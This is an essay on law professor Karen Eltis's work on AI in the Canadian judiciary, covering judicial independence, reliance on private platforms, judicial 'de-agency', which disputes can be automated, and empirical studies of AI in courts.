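# Karen Eltis on Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Decision-Making in the Judiciary

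## Karen Eltis's work on courts and the legal ideas behind it

Karen Eltis is a law professor at the University of Ottawa who studies how digital technology affects courts. Her recent work deals largely with artificial intelligence in the judiciary, including software that helps judges and court staff and software that could do some of the judging itself. She thinks courts should use AI as an aid, but she worries about unplanned reliance on it. She argues that such reliance can move authority from judges to private suppliers, weaken judges' confidence in their own judgment, stop the law from developing, and leave people who cannot afford a lawyer with an inferior form of justice.

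Eltis's arguments are mostly legal and rely on one principle of Canadian constitutional law, judicial independence, which protects judges and courts from outside pressure. Eltis began writing about AI fairly late, after years of work on older technologies.

### From online records to generative AI

Before she taught law, Eltis was a litigation associate in New York. She also clerked for Aharon Barak, chief justice of the Supreme Court of Israel, according to the biography accompanying her *Framing the Issues*. She has served as senior adviser to the National Judicial Institute, which runs courses for Canadian judges. There she worked on technology, ethics and bijuralism, the coexistence of common law and Quebec's civil law in Canada. CIFAR's profile *Karen Eltis* lists three decisions between 2012 and 2021 in which the Supreme Court of Canada cited her work on privacy.

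Privacy was a main concern of Eltis's first book on courts, *Courts, litigants and the digital age* (2012), which focused on the internet. One chapter dealt with judges who do their own research online and cite web pages that later vanish. Others covered electronic court records, how easily readers can identify anonymous litigants, and what people find when they google a judge. Canadian courts are open, so the public may generally attend hearings and read the files. Reading a paper file required a trip to the courthouse, but when the file is online, anyone can find the details of a divorce by searching for a name. The second edition, *Courts, Litigants, and the Digital Age* (Irwin Law, 2016), added newer, related disputes, such as those over the "right to be forgotten" and online intimidation, and proposed handling them through proportionality, which means weighing the competing interests.

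In April 2020 the Canadian Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, set up a task force on COVID-19's effects on the justice system. That October its president, Regehr, announced in *Spotlight on COVID-19 task force* that the association had retained Eltis to write the final report. The report, *No Turning Back*, came out on 17 February 2021 with 18 recommendations and credits her as contributing editor. Most of the recommendations concerned money, training and cooperation between courts. According to the Canadian Bar Association's (2021) summary, one recommendation was that the justice system should consider how AI and other new technologies would affect marginalised groups.

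By then courts were holding hearings on commercial video platforms. In *No turning back*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, CBA National, Eltis said that a handful of companies new to the justice system owned what had become essential infrastructure for it. She worried about security, including where the companies stored the information, but her larger point was about independence. A year and a half later, in the association's podcast interview *Transforming our courts using technology* (2022), she asked whether people want commercial actors to mediate all their dealings with the justice system. She doubted that a business model built for private customers would fit a court, though she did not object to the companies being commercial.

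She also recalled there that more than a decade earlier she had raised a related concern about software that standardises how judges manage cases and can track their productivity. So she was already interested in who controls a court's tools before the pandemic, though this was a smaller part of her work.

Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content from patterns learned in training data, brought the third change. In 2024 Eltis published a French-language article in the *McGill Law Journal* on what new technologies do to courts as institutions. The same year, she and Martin Felsky wrote *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* for the Canadian Judicial Council, a national body of senior judges. Felsky and Eltis (2024) distinguish generative AI from earlier programmed automation because of its "profound implications for the adjudication process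 itself". An online record affects what happens to a case after the hearing and a video platform affects how the judge hears it, but a text generator can supply words and reasoning for the judgment. Eltis is now working with a CIFAR research network on protecting courts from synthetic AI content.

### Judicial independence

Canadian law divides judicial independence into three components. The first is security of tenure, which means that a federally appointed judge serves until 75 unless both houses of Parliament ask for the judge's removal, which they have never done. The second is financial security, which keeps a government from punishing a judge through salary or pension. Independent commissions review judges' pay, usually every four years, so that judges need not bargain with a government that may be a party in cases before them. The third is administrative independence, which is the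 courts' control over administrative matters that directly affect judging, such as which judge hears which case.

The written constitution protects judicial independence in two places, as the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Judicial Independence* (2019) explains. Sections 96 to 100 of the Constitution Act, 1867 cover the superior courts, whose judges the federal government appoints. Section 11(d) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees an independent and impartial tribunal to anyone charged with an offence. Neither expressly covers civil cases before provincially appointed judges. The Supreme Court has helped to close that gap by also treating independence as an unwritten constitutional principle.

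Independence also has an individual and an institutional side. Each judge must be free to decide a case on the law and the evidence, and the court as a body must stand apart from the government and the legislature. Someone can pressure a judge even in a court that runs its own affairs well. The Canadian Judicial Council's *Why Judicial Independence Matters*, a public guide from July 2026, traces this two-sided view to *R. v. Beauregard* (1986). Chief Justice Dickson wrote there that no outsider should interfere with how a judge conducts a case or reaches a decision, and his examples of outsiders included pressure groups, individuals and even other judges. His principle is useful for Eltis's purposes because a private company can be an outsider too.

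In *R. v. Lippé* (1991), Chief Justice Lamer described judicial independence as a means of securing a reasonable perception that judges are impartial. It is not meant as a privilege for judges. Even a fair judge may lose the public's trust if someone with an interest in the result appears able to influence the judge.

### Valente and the four matters

The leading case on administrative independence is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Walter Valente v. Her Majesty the Queen* (1985), usually cited as *Valente v The Queen*. It grew out of a careless-driving prosecution in Ontario, in which a Provincial Court judge declined to rule because he did not think he could pronounce on his own independence. The Supreme Court held that judges of that court were independent enough to satisfy the Charter. On the way it named the three components and said which administrative matters the third protects. Escott,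 in *CJC AI Guidelines for Canadian Courts Leave Room for Improvement*, lists four:

- the assignment of judges
- the sittings of the court
- the court lists, which set out the cases to be heard
- the allocation of courtrooms and the direction of the staff who carry out these functions

Daniel Escott, a research fellow at the University of Victoria, considers this a narrow definition and points out that in 1985 people did these jobs on paper. He argues that AI cannot affect a judge's tenure or salary, so it could only threaten administrative independence. He seems right about tenure and salary, but his conclusion overlooks the freedom that *Beauregard* describes. A program that steered a judge towards one outcome would interfere with how the judge decides, regardless of who controlled the court lists. Escott is more convincing when he says that the connection between AI and judicial independence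 still needs proper study, and that the Supreme Court may have to revisit *Valente*.

The Canadian Judicial Council takes a broader view. In its 2026 guide, it gives much the same list, with courtrooms and staff as separate items, and then says that the categories "are not closed". It suggests that new functions may need to come under exclusive judicial control as electronic case management and digital records change how courts run. The guide, written for the public, gives the opinion of a council of judges and does not bind courts.

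Courts have exclusive authority over their own records, but governments pay for the buildings, the staff and much of the technology. Felsky and Eltis describe the result as shared control over many aspects of court technology. The Council has maintained for more than two decades that governing court information is a judicial function, but some courts are still arguing about what that means. A government that buys software for a court may therefore be making a choice that *Valente* reserves for judges, perhaps without anyone noticing.

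### Procedural fairness

Along with judicial independence, which protects the judge, Eltis's main concern is procedural fairness, the litigant's right to be heard by an impartial decision-maker who actually decides the case. It is close to what American lawyers call due process. Eltis defends it partly with research by Tom Tyler, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, who found that people trust a system they see as fair more than one that is merely efficient, even when they wait longer or lose.

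### Where AI could enter a case

"AI in the courts" covers tools that raise very different problems, from spell-checkers to programs that would issue orders. To see the differences, suppose a landlord in a province where courts hear eviction cases wants to evict a tenant named Nadia, who owes two months' rent. She says she withheld it because the heating had been broken since December.

The first tool Nadia uses might be a chatbot on the court's website. The Action Committee's *Use of AI by Courts*, a statement from a national committee on modernising courts, mentions chatbots that guide people through court processes and help them fill in electronic forms. The website might then send her and the landlord to online dispute resolution, where a platform collects each side's account and guides them towards a settlement, such as a repair date and a payment plan. If they settle, no judge sees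 the file, and whether that is good depends a lot on whether Nadia understood what she was giving up.

If they do not settle, the case moves to case-management software, which might rank the file by urgency, put it on a list, find a date and pick a judge. Most of these tasks fall within the four matters in *Valente*, even though they look like office work. If a supplier or a ministry sets the program's rules for picking judges, the court loses some control over a matter that the constitution reserves for it.

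A predictive tool, software that estimates a likely outcome from past data, could be used at several points. Suppose it shows that landlords won 80 per cent of similar cases. The landlord's lawyer could use that figure to decide whether to offer a deal, much as an experienced lawyer would use memory. Showing the judge the same figure is more serious, because it describes how other tenants fared and contains nothing about whether Nadia's radiators worked.

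After the hearing, the judge might use generative AI to research decisions on withheld rent or to draft a first version of the facts. The tool may hallucinate, which means it presents false content as fact, such as a court decision that does not exist. A judge can catch that by looking up the case. Slant in a draft is harder to catch, because a summary with no errors can still favor the landlord if it opens with the unpaid rent and leaves the heating to the last line.

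Clerical aids are the easiest cases. A judge may dictate reasons, run a spell-check and use a program to correct the grammar. Felsky and Eltis treat spell-checking and dictation as ordinary support, like having an assistant proofread a draft.

At the far end of the range, a judge would delegate the decision itself to a program, which would read both sides' material and decide whether Nadia keeps her home. The guidelines forbid judges to delegate decisions, whether to a law clerk, an assistant or a computer program. A judge who signed the program's eviction order without reading the file would also have delegated the decision. Most of Eltis's arguments concern the middle of the range, where a tool officially only helps the judge, but the judge's own part may shrink without anyone having chosen that.

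### The Canadian Judicial Council

Parliament created the Canadian Judicial Council in 1971 to maintain and improve the work of the superior courts. Its members are the chief justices and associate chief justices of those courts, and the Chief Justice of Canada chairs it. The Council investigates complaints about federally appointed judges and is responsible for their continuing education (Canadian Judicial Council, 2026). Provincial councils handle complaints about provincially appointed judges. In the most serious cases, the Council can recommend a judge's removal, but the decision belongs to Parliament.

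The Canadian Judicial Council does not run the courts. Each chief justice is responsible for scheduling and case management in his or her own court, and the Council (2024) called the AI guidelines "aspirational and advisory" when it released them that October. A reader who commented on Escott's column thought their tone was cautious because the Council is not a general regulator of judges and each court has to settle its own approach to AI. Judicial independence is part of the reason the Council's role is limited. It protects judges from other judges as well as from governments, so a national council that dictated how a judge must work on a case would face the same objection as a minister who did so.

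### Eltis's overall position

Eltis favours adoption, with conditions. She told CBA National in 2021 that refusing to digitise was not an option. In the 2022 podcast she welcomed the end of the profession's psychological resistance to technology, but warned that technology was no "silver bullet" for access to justice. *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts*, a note by Rizk for the University of Ottawa's press office, lists her two chief concerns as dependence on private platforms and the substitution of a "poor man's justice" for a fair hearing. Neither concern leads her to reject AI. In her comparison with the Industrial Revolution, nobody proposed to keep making everything by hand, but after decades of fast food people found that some slow food was worth keeping, and they learned to pick and choose.

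## How AI can move authority from judges to companies and machines

Eltis attaches conditions to the use of AI mostly because of three worries about authority. Courts depend on companies nobody appointed, litigants cannot find out how a program reached its output, and judges who work with such programs may stop trusting their own judgment. These worries are linked, because a court that does not control a tool has trouble explaining its output, and a judge who cannot explain an output has little basis for rejecting it.

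### Dependence on private platforms

Eltis first made the dependence argument about video hearings. In an essay for the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *Judicial Independence and the 'Cyber Pandemic'*, she described courts' reliance on Zoom, Teams and similar services as a "marriage of convenience" that nobody had planned. Eltis (2024), in *Déléguer l'autorité au système*, extended the argument to AI. Put together, it goes like this:

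1. Since 2020, courts have come to rely on private platforms for hearings, storage and case management, and some now use generative AI. They were short of money and staff, and they set no conditions beforehand.
2. Most of the companies are foreign. They go through nothing like the appointment of a judge, and no mechanism holds them to account as decision-makers.
3. Their business is generally to collect data and profit from it, while courts have a duty to protect the sensitive information that litigants give them.
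4. Judicial independence requires courts to be free of outside pressure and to look free of it.
5. Dependence on these companies therefore threatens independence, even if no company ever tries to influence a case.

The third premise is a generalisation that would not fit a supplier whose contract forbids it to reuse court data. The step from the premises to the conclusion is harder to justify. Courts have used private telephone lines and legal databases for decades, and few people think that the telephone company influences judgments. An AI supplier differs because an update can change how its product summarises a case without the court noticing.

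Dame Victoria Sharp, president of the King's Bench Division of the High Court in England and Wales, called this danger "system capture" in her June 2026 lecture *Without Fear or Favour* (Sharp, 2026). She meant that courts could come to depend on a few proprietary systems that outsiders control and update invisibly. She expected a slow drift from standard prompts and summaries to standard risk scores and eventually standard outcomes. Sharp worried more than Eltis does about governments. She said that a model the executive buys may reflect the executive's priorities, even if nobody behaves improperly.

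Yet Sharp also said it would be irresponsible not to use AI. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, had 80,203 open cases at the end of 2025, more than double the 2019 figure. She named listing, one of the administrative matters that *Valente* reserves for Canadian judges, among the tasks AI might help with. She saw no contradiction in this because she was concerned with the criteria the software uses.

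If a company gains this kind of power over a court, constitutional law may not help much, because constitutional rights traditionally restrain the state. Eltis turns to a German doctrine called *Drittwirkung*, or "third party effect", which extends fundamental rights to relations between private parties. In her modified version, she applies it according to what a private group does. If the group is powerful enough to stand in for the state, courts may have a duty to interpret the law so that it protects citizens and judicial independence from that group. Her example is the Israeli case *Shavit v. Rishon Lezion Jewish Burial Society* (1999), in which an ostensibly private society performed a public function and so had to respect constitutional values such as human dignity.

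Suppose the platform that hosted Nadia's eviction hearing changed its terms so it could train AI on the recordings. Under contract law alone, the main issue would be whether the court had agreed to the change. Under *Drittwirkung*, a judge would interpret the contract in light of Nadia's privacy and the court's independence, and might refuse to enforce the new term.

Eltis calls the doctrine "a rough starting point", which seems right. A burial society is local, so a local court can give it orders, while a platform may have its servers and head office abroad. It is also unclear whether a video platform stands in for the state when a judge still presides over the hearing. The doctrine would fit better if a company's program sorted or settled the cases.

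Escott, who thinks AI could threaten only administrative independence, objects that the harm is unproven. He says many of the concerns in the Canadian guidelines, which Eltis co-wrote, "play on hypotheticals". Eltis also names administrative independence, and the perception of it, as the component that appears most affected, but the two disagree about whether anyone has shown an effect.

Escott has the better case on actual interference. Neither Eltis's essay nor her article gives an example of a supplier influencing a Canadian court. In *Transparency, AI, and the Future of Chinese Courts*, Benjamin Liebman, a Columbia law professor who studies Chinese courts, told Wang that executives outside China could use AI to weaken their courts, but added, "We haven't seen this."

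Eltis can reply that appearances also matter, and *Lippé* supports that point, but her reply depends on a prediction about what people will come to believe. She was careful about that prediction in her 2022 interview with the Canadian Bar Association, saying that she saw no crisis of trust and that the effect would become clear only in a few years.

### Opacity and the Houston teachers' case

Eltis argues that a decision is legitimate only if the litigants and the public can know who made it and by what authority. AI makes this harder to know. If a program's suggestion shaped the judgment, part of the decision came from a source that nobody appointed. People may see that as an unauthorised appointment, as interference with the judge's work, or even as the judge giving up the job. AI may also conflict with common law procedure, under which the parties supply the evidence and arguments and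 judges can do only limited research of their own. An AI suggestion may draw on material that neither side has seen or had a chance to answer.

Eltis thinks the common proposal that courts demand transparency does not help, because the program matches patterns, which is not the same as having a reason that someone could explain. She quotes the French writers Antoine Garapon and Jean Lassègue, who say that nobody can follow a computer's billions of operations step by step. She thinks promising transparency gives people a false sense of security.

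Eltis's argument does not distinguish between programs that are opaque because they are secret and programs that are opaque because they are complex. Disclosure would make the secret ones open to inspection. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on the tools that American courts use to predict reoffending or failure to appear, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that most seem to use old-fashioned statistics. The Public Safety Assessment combines nine factors with weights rounded to whole numbers, so a defence lawyer could presumably check a score by hand. COMPAS, a commercial tool, is harder to check because its owner publishes little about it, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum.

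Eltis's argument works better for generative AI, where even full access to the model would not give a litigant reasons to contest. A chatbot can produce reasons on request, but Sharp pointed out that an explanation generated afterwards is not necessarily the reason for the original output. The same is sometimes true of a judge's written reasons, but the judge takes responsibility for them and an appeal court can test them. The guidelines Eltis co-wrote call for explainability, meaning reasons that people can understand and contest, not just disclosure of the code.

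As legal support, Eltis writes that a court recently found automated decision-making unconstitutional in the evaluation of Texas teachers. She cites *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), but the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas did not rule the practice unconstitutional in that case.

The Houston school district had rated its teachers from 2011 to 2015 partly with software from a private company, SAS. The software scored each teacher by comparing their students' progress on standardised tests with the state average for the same grade or course. The district then used the ratio of that score to its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to place the teacher in one of five categories. It aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers who were rated ineffective.

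SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and would not show them even to the district, which did not check the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get and still could not reproduce the scores. Correcting one teacher's score meant paying to run the whole district's analysis again, which could change every other teacher's score. Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested because the samples had been destroyed. An appeal court had found that unfair, and Smith thought the same principle applied to the teachers.

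But Smith was ruling on the district's request for summary judgment, which decides a claim without a trial. He refused the request on procedural due process, the American counterpart of procedural fairness, and granted it on every other claim. One of the claims he rejected was that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. He held that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". His refusal let the due process claim continue and was not a final finding that the system was unconstitutional. He strongly favoured the teachers on that claim, however, and wrote that if an agency's secret algorithms are incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy.

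Eltis also cites a 2023 news story about a temporary halt to a newer Houston evaluation system, but that seems to have been a different kind of dispute. According to Defender Network's *Harris County judge blocks HISD new evaluation system*, the union complained that the district had not obtained proper approval from teachers.

The 2017 ruling supports a narrower claim than Eltis's. The teachers' problem was secrecy, and access to the code and data might have solved it. The case also concerned an employer rather than a court. In a footnote, Smith mentioned a case closer to Eltis's subject, *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a Wisconsin court allowed a computerised risk score in sentencing because the score did not determine the sentence. That reasoning holds only if judges feel free to disregard the score.

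### De-agency

Houston's school district made a similar assumption when it said that the SAS score was only one factor, which a hearing officer might or might not consider. Smith replied that it "beggars belief" that an officer would freely disregard the score the district used to identify bad teachers.

Eltis expects judges who rely on AI to lose autonomy, authority and confidence, which she calls de-agency. At first, the judge keeps the power to decide and only has to oversee the program. But the judge usually knows much less about the technology than the company that built it, and generative AI sounds confident even when it hallucinates. A judge who disagrees with the program may start to doubt their own view, and agreeing is quicker anyway. Over time, the judge gets less practice at deciding unaided, which is another reason to defer. Outsiders would see little of this, since the judge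 still signs every decision.

Software that tracks judges' productivity, an older concern of Eltis's, could further discourage judges from questioning a program's summary. When someone is counting finished cases, time spent questioning the summary looks wasted.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a program too much. Cofone (2021), in *AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a chapter on Canadian law, says this bias blurs the line between using AI and being replaced by it. But Cofone also describes algorithmic aversion, where people who have seen a program make a mistake trust it too little. A judge who has caught a program inventing a case might react this way, so psychology alone does not establish that AI leads to de-agency.

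Eltis draws her evidence from China. In *Automating Fairness*, Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) describe how Chinese courts published tens of millions of judgments and used automated pattern analysis to monitor judges, standardise decisions and observe social trends. They also found that the data were incomplete and the algorithms often untested. Their abstract lists diminished judicial authority as a risk, and says only that the spread of algorithmic governance and attacks on judicial authority "could be intertwined". Eltis repeats that last point just as cautiously, but elsewhere she cites the study as noting diminished authority and calls de-agency a documented phenomenon, which goes further than the abstract does.

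Liebman, who co-wrote the study, told Wang that judges did not expect algorithms to replace them soon, and that the algorithms served to flag decisions out of line with similar cases. He thought AI would be most useful in routine cases, where courts need it least. But he shared Eltis's concern about companies, since a black box "shifts power to the algorithm writer".

Later research shows more clearly that China's "smart courts" are meant to strengthen the supervision of judges as well as to improve services (Papagianneas, *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, 2023). The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026), based on fieldwork and documents, reports that judges must search for similar cases, which an algorithm selects. One provincial high court described the change as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

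All this is good evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show that judges have lost confidence, because a judge who follows the algorithm while a superior is watching may privately think it is wrong. Some judges also push back. The Jamestown Foundation discusses a report on a digital supervision platform at a court in Yibin, Sichuan, where many judges had been resisting supervision.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to Canada. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) compared Chinese courts with American, British and Australian ones and found that the courts mean very different things by words such as "transparency" and "fairness". Canadian law protects judges from interference even by other judges, so de-agency there would probably have to come from habit and trust.

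### Whether judges defer to AI

The largest body of evidence comes from American bail, sentencing and parole decisions, and it does not show judges deferring much to predictive tools, which they often override. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed studies published mainly between 2010 and 2025 and concluded that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Judges may have good reason to override these tools. In one earlier review of pretrial tools, accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Still, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence on when overriding a tool improves or worsens decisions. Their search was not meant to be exhaustive, and it excluded software that generates documents.

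That omission matters a lot for Eltis's argument. A risk score is a single output, and researchers can count how often judges depart from it. A draft judgment orders the facts and frames the dispute, and a judge could rewrite half the sentences and keep the framing. Sharp had this in mind when she warned of an attractive formulation that "subtly narrows the judge's own analysis". She thinks independence includes freedom from "hidden dependencies" that shape an answer before the judge has finished reasoning. This is very close to de-agency, although Sharp, like Eltis, gave no example of it happening to a judge.

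The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes*, from April 2026, reports interviews with a small group of judges in several jurisdictions who were early adopters of generative AI. Some used it only to summarise transcripts or to learn technical vocabulary before an expert testified. Others loaded court rules into a system and told it to answer only from those rules, cite its sources and flag uncertainty. These judges do not sound passive, but early adopters are probably more skilled and curious than the colleagues who will follow them.

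In the same account's example of the framing problem, an AI system asked for a legal framework on employment discrimination may produce one that leans towards the defence, because defence lawyers publish more commentary online. The Cyberjustice Laboratory also reports a worry that overly strict disclosure rules may lead to "shadow use", where judges keep using AI without disclosing it. Litigants would then have no way of knowing that a program had played a part in the decision, which Eltis says they are entitled to know.

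For *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen ran three one-hour focus groups in 2025 with 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court. Several had tried AI and distrusted it. One asked it about a familiar case and got a plausible summary that stated the opposite of the actual decision. For now, these judges seem more likely to trust AI too little than too much.

Their fears about the future were much like Eltis's. One worried that junior judges would generate model answers and never learn to criticise them. Another thought that judges would stop going to the source documents, where they now notice things that do not fit. There was also concern that the public would suspect judges of "rubber-stamping a machine's answer".

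One judge was "absolutely certain" that AI could save 10 per cent of his or her time by reading the paperwork and suggesting the right answer. Another wanted AI to write about three-quarters of a judgment, covering the facts, the law and the parties' arguments, and leave the judge to add the decision. Eltis would presumably worry about both ideas, especially the first, because the judge would see the suggested answer before forming a view.

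Focus groups record what judges think about AI, so they may not reveal excessive deference, because people who defer too much may not know that they do. One participant imagined a randomised trial in which half the judges got help from AI and researchers compared how often each group's decisions were appealed. Another objected that it would take 500 years to collect enough data. Appeals would also be an indirect measure of de-agency, which is about judges' confidence in deciding for themselves. Researchers could test for it more directly by asking judges to write down a provisional decision before seeing the program's output, then recording how often they changed it and whether the change was an improvement.

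## Which disputes need a human judge

If working alongside AI makes judges lose confidence, courts can limit the harm by choosing which cases involve it. Eltis said in her 2022 interview with the Canadian Bar Association that a court may automate a dispute because of its nature, but never because the parties cannot pay for anything better.

### The sorting test

Eltis based her test on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. She argued that a dispute suits automation if a simple rule applies straightforwardly and the judge would have little discretion, as in small claims and traffic court. She considered constitutional cases poorly suited to automation because they require a great deal of discretion. Her test does not depend on the comparison with Kahneman, which is loose because he blamed fast thinking for many human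 errors and a program that applies a fixed rule does not use intuition.

Eltis cited British Columbia as a success because she thought online dispute resolution there had given people quick results without making them miss work. She presumably meant the province's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and condominium disputes online. Its software helps people understand their position and negotiate, but if they do not settle, a human tribunal member decides the case. British Columbia is therefore good evidence that simple disputes can be resolved outside a courtroom, but weaker evidence that no human is needed to decide them.

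The test also works only if someone can tell a simple dispute from a hard one before hearing it. Nadia's landlord would call their case simple, because she owes two months' rent and the lease sets out the consequences. It becomes hard only when somebody listens to her account of the heating. One way around this is to sort the steps within a case rather than whole cases. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) summarises a paper in which three American writers propose a way to find the parts of a court's workflow that could use AI without offending due process. A court might then let software add up Nadia's arrears and leave the dispute about the heating to a judge.

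Eltis relies on Tom Tyler's research to explain why courts should not choose procedures for speed alone. A quick automated ruling could reduce trust in a court more than a slow hearing would. But people might come to see some automated procedures as fair, so Tyler's research does not show that every case needs a human judge. Her interviewer, Yves Faguy, said that many people cannot afford to wait for a fair hearing. Eltis agreed that cost was the justice system's most important problem.

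### The Persons Case

Eltis wants human judges in constitutional cases mainly because she thinks the law would otherwise stop developing. Her example is *Edwards v Canada*, known as the Persons Case. The constitution let the Governor General appoint "qualified persons" to the Senate, and five women from Alberta asked whether that included women. In 1929 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, then Canada's highest court of appeal, held that it did. Lord Sankey called the constitution "a living tree capable of growth and expansion within its natural limits". His phrase gave its name to the living tree doctrine, the principle that courts should read the constitution as capable of growth and not fixed to its original meaning.

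Eltis argues that an algorithm conforms to the past by treating new cases like the old ones they resemble. In 1929, a program that followed precedent would have ruled that women were not "persons", and in the 2022 interview she said it would have been "perfectly correct" to do so. She added that groups too small to win elections often depend on courts to advance their rights, which a court cannot do if it only repeats earlier rulings. She thinks a system that ruled this way would probably be unconstitutional in Canada.

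But human judges had already reached the result she attributes to the algorithm. In 1928 all five Supreme Court of Canada judges who heard the case decided that women could not sit in the Senate. Chief Justice Anglin reasoned that the constitution's words kept the meaning they had in 1867, when the common law barred women from public office. So having a human on the bench was not enough, and the women won because they could appeal to a second court that was free to read the constitution differently.

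Eltis's argument still holds in a changed form, in which the danger comes more from uniformity than from the absence of a human. Human judges disagree with one another, and a losing party can benefit from that disagreement on appeal. If the trial court and the appeal court both relied on the same AI model, they might make the same mistake, and the appeal would be much less useful.

The case also had to reach a court. Eltis cites Garapon and Lassègue's worry that people who trust predictive tools too much will bring fewer cases. A tool that gave the five women almost no chance would have predicted the Supreme Court's decision correctly, and a cautious lawyer might have told them to give up.

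The living tree doctrine has become part of Canadian case law since 1929, so a program that followed precedent faithfully would have to apply it. It is less clear whether the program could apply the doctrine to a claim that no court has yet accepted. The Persons Case would be a poor test of this, because any current language model's training data includes the outcome.

### How language models treat precedent

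In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 American federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent, to test which had more influence on the model. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had responded in much the same way, but the judges had been swayed by sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to act more like a judge, but none worked.

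This is roughly the behaviour Eltis fears, but the judges didn't clearly do better. A judge who goes easier on a likeable defendant may be showing mercy or favouritism, and both differ from the Privy Council's reasoning about the Senate. Nathalie Smuha, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), would probably view the judges more favourably. She draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum to argue that good judging takes some inherently human virtues as well as knowledge of the law.

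In an April 2026 lecture, covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, Posner described a further experiment, in which judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner thought this strength might also be a weakness, since law students are rigid too, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The result is still encouraging for Eltis's sorting test, because she wants machines to handle cases that a clear rule settles, and the models applied the rules better than the judges did.

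Models are less consistent when the law is unclear. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) includes a reanalysis of an earlier study by Choi, who put five contested legal questions to GPT-4.1 and reworded each one 2,000 times. Rewording changed the verdict at most 3 per cent of the time on two of the questions, and 2 to 9 per cent of the time on a third. On the other two, the model's verdicts split almost evenly. Choi chose questions of the most contested kind that reach appeal courts, so the model would probably be more consistent in ordinary cases.

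Eltis expects rigidity in hard cases, but these results suggest that a model may also be arbitrary. Arbitrariness would not help the law grow, because a court is supposed to have a reason for departing from precedent, and a change of wording is not one. Posner made a similar point about close calls when he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and newer ones may be more consistent.

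### Bias

Eltis also expects AI to entrench past discrimination. If earlier decisions treated a group unfairly, a tool that learns from those decisions will repeat the pattern, and its output may look neutral. Most of her examples come from policing. In one, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition search wrongly matched her to a suspect. According to the *New York Times* report that Eltis quotes, Woodruff was the sixth person to report such a false accusation, and all six were Black.

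These serious cases show software misidentifying faces, which is a different fault from a court tool copying old judgments. An experiment on consumer claims is closer to Eltis's concern. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), language models decided requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims under written rules, with records of past cases to consult. On close calls, the models tended to follow the recorded outcomes of similar cases. For one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, this effect was tens of points when the past cases were near copies of the new one and much smaller otherwise. In the two models tested for it, the facts of the past cases shifted decisions in the opposite direction.

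A system like this can repeat a wrong decision simply because someone recorded it. The requests were fictional, but they were the small, rule-bound kind that Eltis considers safest to automate. So automation may entrench past errors in routine cases as well as constitutional ones.

The best evidence from real courts is more reassuring. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a field experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, close to the trial one British judge imagined. They randomly assigned each judge to receive an AI assistant called JudgeGPT with training in how to use it, the assistant with only general training, or the general training alone. They found little evidence that the assistant changed gender bias or pro-Muslim bias in the language of the judges' opinions. Appeals fell slightly in districts with more exposure to the assistant.

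The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because biased wording is only one sign of bias, and a judge can rule unfairly against someone in polite language. The judges also used JudgeGPT mainly for legal research and help with writing, and still made the decisions themselves. Eltis's claim about hardened discrimination has a plausible mechanism, but it remains a prediction for courts.

### Two-tier justice and bulk filing

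Eltis uses "two-tier justice" to mean a system in which people with money get human lawyers and judges, and people without it get automated substitutes such as chatbots. She also quotes Drew Simshaw, an American law professor, who describes two other ways AI could fail to close the gap. Expensive law firms might be the only ones able to use legal AI well, or AI might change nothing and leave many people without help.

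Her more original claim is that AI could lead banks and large landlords to sue over many small debts they used to ignore because going to court cost more than the debt was worth. AI could detect a missed payment and file a claim almost at once. Most of the people sued would have no lawyer, and many would lose by default because they didn't respond. Courts adopt AI to clear their backlogs, but these claims would add to them, and most of the new defendants would be poor.

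Eltis describes the chatbots as a possibility. She is less careful about the extra lawsuits, which she introduces as an effect that has already occurred. Her main support is a 2023 *Wired* article by Keith Porcaro, which is largely a forecast, and she acknowledges that there is very little research on the subject.

Bulk lawsuits existed before generative AI, however. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, Arbel cites earlier American research on debt collection, in which companies won large numbers of default judgments against people who could not afford a defence. One 2022 work he cites found that these "assembly-line plaintiffs" were still growing, partly because their technology had improved. Eltis's premise that small debts were too expensive to pursue was therefore already out of date for some American creditors. AI may extend the practice to smaller debts and smaller creditors.

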